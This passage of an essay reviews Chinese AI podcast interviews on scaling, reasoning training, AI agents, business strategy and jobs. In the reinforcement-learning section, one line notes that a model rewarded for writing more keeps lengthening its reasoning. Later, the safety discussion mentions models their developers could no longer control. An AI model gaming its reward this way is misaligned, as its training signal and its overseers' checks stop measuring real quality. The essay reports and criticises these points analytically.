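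Wang's answer was to build an AI doctor. He argued that this was a way to reach AGI, because a system that could do a doctor's work would need most of the abilities people mean by AGI. This test is narrower than Yang's and easier to check. Building an AI doctor also fits Zhu's later advice about specialized data and becoming part of a customer's work, although hospitals are slow to buy and a made-up answer can injure a patient.

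Baichuan first spread itself across several industries, including finance. In 2025 it cut back to concentrate on medicine, while several of its co-founders left. Wang admitted that the company had tried to do too much. In August 2025 it released a medical model, Baichuan-M2, for anyone to download. The company survived, but mostly by giving up the race to build general-purpose models. Zhu's 2024 question to Wang about how the business would make money was fair.

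### Li Guangmi and the next thing to scale

Li Guangmi, the founder and chief executive of Shixiang, wants more spending and discusses the same dispute with Zhang in a regular series they call a quarterly review of large models. The fourth review was about the limits of pre-training and the turn to reinforcement learning. Li still supported scaling, since reinforcement learning gave developers another way to use computing power once they ran into the data wall that Yang described.

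The method has worked best in programming, but in the eighth review, of 24 December 2025, Li extends the argument to other abilities. He compares ChatGPT and coding to Amazon's early book business, which Amazon used to build its warehouses, delivery network and customer base before adding other goods. He suggests that a model company can start with chat or code and add other abilities by adding data. The comparison comes from one of several long Chinese passages that are readable in StationLM's automatic transcript, which garbles much of the talk.

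The comparison has the same problem as Yang's general agent. Amazon could ship toasters through much the same warehouses as books, but an AI lab may have to build a new way to check results for each kind of work.

In her introduction to that episode, Zhang says that a realist mood about AGI is returning. Li rejects the word "bubble" and prefers "war", meaning a contest for money and users in which many investors will lose what they put in. In one of the opening clips, a speaker who is probably Li says that much of the podcast's purpose is to urge Chinese technology companies to buy more chips and give young researchers more chances to use them, which makes him an advocate as well as an analyst.

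Even so, some of his comments resemble Zhu's. He says that for Meta, another model that tops the benchmarks would be like handing in homework, and that the company needs a hit on the scale of ChatGPT to support the $120 billion he expects it to invest the following year.

He also tries to work out how OpenAI could pay its bills. He supposes that by 2030 it has 400 million subscribers each paying $200 a year, or $80 billion a year in total. OpenAI had already committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, so these subscriptions would cover less than half of it.

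Zhang then says that if the rest of the money has to come from replacing workers, everything depends on whether AI can take over that part of the labor market. Li answers that this depends on how capable the models become and whether AI is cheaper than a person by then. He says the cost of AI is essentially the cost of electricity. He thinks existing methods can very likely make models smarter than the great majority of office workers.

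Her question is a good one because it shows that, in an optimistic revenue forecast, the income that would justify the spending is largely what people now earn as wages. Li treats this as a matter of price and doesn't address what the displaced workers would live on or who would be responsible for the work once a model does it. Electricity alone is also too low an estimate of the cost, since somebody has to buy the chips and check the results.

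Jobs came up again in the ninth review, in April 2026, along with the idea that coding is the route to AGI. The case for that idea is stronger than the Amazon comparison suggests. Much office work happens on a computer, so a model that writes and runs its own programs can do parts of it without separate training for each task. If that is right, programmers are only the first group whose wages are at risk, and Zhu's application companies face the same threat as everyone else who sells office work.

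## Li Xiang, Xiao Hong and the researchers who explain the models

The coding models that Li Guangmi was counting on owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. Zhang had devoted an episode to the method in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek and Moonshot published reports on it. Her guest, Pan Jiayi (潘家怡), a doctoral student in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, went through the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and OpenAI's o1. All three models reason in writing before they answer. The episode was a technical lesson, and its title mentions only the reports.

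### How a model learns to reason

The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives correct ones a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0. DeepSeek's method then compares each reward with the rest of the group, using A = (r − m)/s, where r is the reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

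Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model makes eight attempts. In four of them it answers immediately, and one is right. In the other four it works in steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408), and three are right. Half of the attempts are correct, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt therefore scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The quick answers add up to −2 and the worked ones to +2. This makes the model more likely to work in steps, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

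DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Over many rounds, the model's solutions grew from a few hundred tokens to several thousand, and it began to go back and check its work. Its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, as jianyuh (2025) explains in a set of reading notes. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a small set of good examples and then ran several stages of reinforcement learning.

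The formula also shows a limit of the method. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore depends heavily on choosing problems the model can solve at least some of the time. Moonshot's report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), describes ordering the problems by difficulty and returning to those the model gets wrong. Moonshot let the reasoning run to 128,000 tokens but penalized length, because a model that earns more reward by writing more will otherwise keep making its reasoning longer.

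OpenAI had shown with o1 that accuracy rises with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Months later, Synthesis AI noted that there was still no definitive source on how OpenAI's reasoning models worked. Pan could therefore explain the other two models from the methods their makers had published, but could explain o1 only from its results.

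### Li Xiang's reasons for building a model

Li Xiang, the founder of the carmaker Li Auto, talked to Zhang in a livestream in December 2024. His company was spending heavily on models at the time, even though driving has no set of correct answers to check them against. Alibaba has reposted an English version of the transcript from Aifaner. The translation sometimes confuses Li with his products, because Li Auto's Chinese name, 理想 ("ideal"), sounds like his own.

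Zhang asked Li Xiang whether he was following a trend, since he had first spoken of becoming a global leader in AI two months after ChatGPT appeared. Li said the company had decided on that goal by September 2022 and announced it in early 2023 to attract talent. Zhang suggested that calling Li Auto an AI company was just a way to tell a bigger story. Li replied that it spent more than 10 billion yuan a year on research and development, nearly half of it on AI. He also gave a more personal reason. He said his biggest regret about Autohome, the car website he had founded earlier, was choosing one tree when he could have had the forest.

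Her best question was why, if AI mattered so much, Li Auto had been the last in its industry to start on smart driving. Li Xiang said the company had been the weakest at raising money, so it had to get the car right first and could pay for more only after its stock-market listings in 2020 and 2021. Zhu's objection to model start-ups applies less to Li Auto, because it could fund a model from car sales. Li Xiang compared foundation models to the operating system and programming language of the AI era, and he wanted Li Auto's to rank among the top three in China.

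Li Xiang described three stages of AGI, defined by how much responsibility a person hands over. In the first, AI makes people more capable, but they still make the decisions and answer for the results. He placed Level 3 driving here and called it supervised, although constant supervision is usually part of the definition of Level 2. In the second stage, AI takes on a whole task and is responsible for the outcome. For example, a Level 4 car could collect his child from school without a driver on standby. In the third, AI becomes a "silicon-based family member" that runs the household without instructions and knows him better than he knows himself. He said it would preserve his memory after his body was gone, and he believed his team could build it in their lifetime.

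This idea of AGI centers on home life much more than Yang's does, and it is harder to test because families have no agreed standard for judging how well their lives are organized.

Li Xiang expected his driving model and his language model to merge into a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in images and words and produces movements. An end-to-end driving model learns to turn what the cameras see directly into steering and braking. He thought this kind of model relied too much on compressed memory and would need a language model's understanding to reach Level 4. The language model would need to learn about three-dimensional space, which flat images can't fully convey. He told Zhang that Li Auto would certainly build humanoid robots, but not until it had solved driving. He argued that a car is the easiest robot to build because roads have standard signs and trained users, and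 driving means avoiding contact with things.

Zhang doesn't ask about danger or control in the transcript, which is a serious gap in a conversation about a machine that would pick up children and manage a home without being asked. She does ask whether people will stop driving once robotaxis arrive, but Li answers as a carmaker, saying that cheaper self-driving cars will make more families want their own.

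Li Auto has since put part of the plan into its cars. Its own VLA model and agent are standard on two electric SUVs launched in the second half of 2025, according to a company stock-exchange filing. Gasgoo's *AI and Embodied Intelligence Are Not a Diversion for Li Auto* reports that 80 percent of users were using the driving model each month by the end of that year. The figure does not measure how safely the cars drive. Li Xiang now expects Level 4 between 2028 and 2033, according to Gasgoo's *From Building Cars to 'Building Humans'*, so his second stage of AGI is still years away for cars.

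### Li Auto's part in the talks

Li Auto staged the December conversation, at least in part. It presented the stream under its own title, AI Talk, and LongPort's *Li Xiang publicly speaks out after 9 months* calls the event a press meeting that Li Xiang held. Aifaner's editor adds that the company supplied the video, text and subtitles, and jokes that this left nobody else room to think. Wallstreetcn's *Li Xiang discusses the latest Global Strategy of "Ideal* calls the same talk an exclusive interview with Zhang. None of these accounts reports that Li Auto paid her or Tencent.

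The quotations are probably accurate, since they come from the speaker's own company, and they are a good guide to what Li Auto wanted investors and engineers to hear. They are weaker evidence for claims that flatter the company, such as that it chose AI before ChatGPT. The lack of questions about danger is also harder to interpret, because Zhang may not have asked any, or the company may have left them out of the text it prepared.

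A second AI Talk followed in May 2025. Li Fusheng (2025) reported that Li Xiang complained in an interview that week that AI was improving fast "but my working hours haven't shortened". The article doesn't name the interviewer, but the date matches the talk with Zhang. Li Xiang now sorted AI by its use, first as a source of information, then as an assistant, and finally as an agent that does the work in a person's place. China Daily quotes him saying the key question was whether an agent could replace a human in "a high-intensity, professional task". This was his clearest remark about jobs, but he meant it as a test of whether AI was any good, and the report doesn't mention what would happen to the professionals.

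### Xiao Hong's bet on other companies' models

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, took the opposite view on owning a model. He had already built and sold a business that made tools for WeChat. In 2022 he started Monica, a browser extension that soon offered all the major models in one place. In ChinaTalk's *Manus*, a collection of translated interviews, he says he would not consider training a large model without a big enough business to support it. Poe, an app that was essentially a shell around other companies' models, had grown fast, and he concluded from this that a perfect shell would still be worth a lot.

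His company, Butterfly Effect, launched the agent Manus on 6 March 2025. Manus used several models, and a co-founder confirmed that Anthropic's Claude was among them. The company published no code, weights or detailed paper, as Fortune (2025) noted. Building on existing models probably cost it far less than training one.

Zhang's three-hour interview with Xiao came out within days. The blogger 立委 (2025) wrote it up with great admiration in *Xiao Hong (Red)*. According to his notes, Xiao adapted an old joke about Intel's Andy Grove and Microsoft's Bill Gates, in which new software uses up every gain in chip speed. Xiao argued that however strong a model becomes, an application company can use up that strength and turn it into something people notice. He advised companies to guess what the next model would be able to do, build the product early and wait.

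He also described a moment when this seemed to work. The team asked Manus how many animals appeared at a certain point in a YouTube video. It opened the video, skipped forward on its own, and looked at the right frame. Xiao said it felt like creating a life.

Xiao expected ByteDance and other giants to catch up quickly, but he thought founders were wrong to predict the outcome from a rival's resources. People had once assumed that Baidu would win at recommendations because it had the best algorithm engineers, and then ByteDance entered the market and changed it. Xiao preferred to think in terms of game theory, where each new player changes everyone else's best move. He didn't see model companies as enemies.

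Xiao's comparison with Microsoft is the weak point, because Intel never sold a serious rival to Windows, whereas Anthropic sells both a model and its own agents. Yao Shunyu, the Google DeepMind researcher, told Zhang that the coding company Cursor had been a close partner of Anthropic until Anthropic released Claude Code and became a competitor. Xiao also told an interviewer that the data from his browser extension would set the company apart. Yao doubted this kind of advantage too, and said he had not yet seen any product where users' data improved the service enough to keep rivals out.

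Xiao's co-founder, Ji Yichao, known as Peak, gave Zhang a better defense in another three-hour interview. AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus* reports that he compared Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, and Manus to a cooked dish, because the company's own work made a difference. That work included running long tasks reliably, recovering from errors and deciding when to ask the user. It cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Ji thought training a model was a worse gamble, a "model lottery" in which even the winner might have no product anyone would buy.

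On jobs, Ji told Zhang that Manus was designed not to replace people, only to free up their hands. Yet the benchmark the company cared about was the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid freelance work an AI can finish to a client's standard. When the index appeared in October 2025, Manus ranked first, completing 2.5 percent of projects. Xiao was less careful in an interview that ChinaTalk doesn't identify. He called white-collar life perhaps "a detour for mankind" and hoped that AI would let people work less, exercise more and attend to their spiritual lives, but didn't explain how they would be paid. Neither ChinaTalk's excerpts nor 立委's notes contain a question about danger or loss of control.

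### The sale to Meta

Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. By the end of the year, its annual revenue had reached about $100 million, and Meta had agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $3 billion. ByteDance had offered $30 million in early 2024. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

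The Chinese government blocked the deal and ordered the companies to undo it on 27 April 2026, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Semafor's *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get*, an opinion column, said Xiao and another co-founder were reportedly barred from leaving China while Meta's lawyers worked out how to separate the businesses. In August, TIME's *Xiao Hong* (2026) named Xiao one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

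The price suggests that a company without its own model could become very valuable. We don't know whether Manus could have stayed independent, since Xiao had chosen to sell. Yao, who recorded his interview before the order, guessed that Meta mainly wanted a strong product team in Asia, and he couldn't see why Meta didn't build the product itself. Xiao had said that geopolitics was beyond his control and that he could only treat it as an input. Geopolitics then stopped the sale, and owning a model would not have prevented that.

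### Yao Shunyu on training and the laboratories

The Yao who works at Google DeepMind (姚顺宇, not his Tencent namesake 姚顺雨) joined Anthropic in 2024 and left a year later. There he worked in a group of ten or eleven people on the kind of training Pan had explained, before OpenAI released o1.

The group aimed to improve coding, and its first large result was Claude 3.7. Yao credits the ease of checking code, and also GitHub, where programmers share their work, because it holds decades of good code that can be turned into exercises. The research took two or three months and the training about two more. He later learned that OpenAI had used quite different algorithms and data, and both approaches had worked.

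When Zhang asks for technical tips, he says they would mostly mislead. One set of machines generates a model's attempts and another updates the model, and the two can differ slightly in their arithmetic or in the version of the model they are running. A lab with a large mismatch needs an algorithm that keeps training stable, while one with a small mismatch can focus on results. So a competitor who copies the algorithm without the machinery may gain nothing. Confidentiality also limits what he can tell her, and he answers several questions with a laugh and "can't say".

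Yao does not think pre-training has reached its limit. Some laboratories may have run out of data, as Yang says the industry has, but Yao suspects that most laboratories that stopped making progress have a bug. For example, they may have chosen the wrong amount of data for each model size when they measured the scaling law. Around the time of Claude 3.7, he had believed the gains were nearly over. He gives no figures, and his employer benefits from the belief that pre-training can still improve models, but he limits his forecast to the next four months.

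Yao thinks the laboratories differ most in who can make a decision. At Anthropic, the technical leaders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish are also co-founders, so they can convince researchers and commit the company. When people noticed that Claude 3 wrote code unusually well, probably through a lucky choice by one team, management put all the company's effort into coding. He says OpenAI could not do this, at least after its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left. Google can keep several lines of research going and catch up when one succeeds. It has also turned pre-training into an engineering project with a named person responsible for each part, which Yao thinks suits it well.

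### China, jobs and safety

Yao says he left Anthropic partly because he disagreed with chief executive Dario Amodei's hostility to China. He thought Amodei was entitled to his views but had pushed them to an emotional extreme for the head of a company. When Zhang asks how much this disagreement counted in his decision, Yao says about 40 percent, and that wanting to learn something new counted for more.

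Yao thinks the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed over the past year or more, but he won't predict that it will close, because China has much less computing power. The shortage has made Chinese labs good at distillation, or learning from a stronger model's output. Yao considers it unethical and rather foolish to train a model directly on large amounts of text from Claude, because it shows that the lab doesn't know what it wants to build. He is more interested in labs that use other companies' models to help prepare data or grade answers, although he calls this a commercial gray area. When Zhang asks which companies do which, he names some, but she agrees to his request to bleep them out, so listeners can't check the accusation. He does say that ByteDance probably distills the least.

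Zhang is more direct about jobs with Yao than with Li Xiang, and asks him when AI will completely replace programmers. Yao expects this to happen gradually and says layoffs have already begun. He says AI will make a few people stronger and take away most people's unique value. He imagines one programmer in a thousand doing everyone's work for a hundred times the present salary. He stresses that these numbers are figurative, but taken literally they would mean a 90 percent fall in total pay. Asked what programmers should do, he suggests learning to plan large projects and work with AI, then adds that in six months AI may also be able to do that.

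Yao's experience also casts doubt on Li Xiang's test of shorter hours. Models write at least 90 percent of his code, and he thinks he can try out ideas 20 to 50 times faster. He works longer days as a result, because there is always another experiment to run.

Yao begins the discussion of safety by saying that no organization can now stop AI. He describes Anthropic's plan as building the best model so that others will listen to the company about safety. He calls this naive, because several companies will have equally good models and one company's rules bind only itself. He would prefer a system that enforces itself, and compares it to nuclear deterrence, in which several countries hold back because each can destroy the others.

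This is a fair criticism of relying on one company's good intentions. But deterrence, when it works, restrains governments that fear retaliation. It would not restrain a model that its own developer could no longer control, and it becomes less reliable as more groups acquire the technology, which Yao predicts they will. Zhang does not ask how his version of deterrence would work. She turns to Anthropic's research on what happens inside its models, which he says has produced interesting results in relatively simple networks.

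A few minutes later Yao predicts that within six to twelve months AI will carry out whole research projects, from the first hypothesis through the code and results to the next hypothesis. His work at Google is meant to help bring this about. Zhang asks whether "very soon" means four months, but doesn't ask who would check the research, and then moves on to what Yao had expected of Anthropic when he left.
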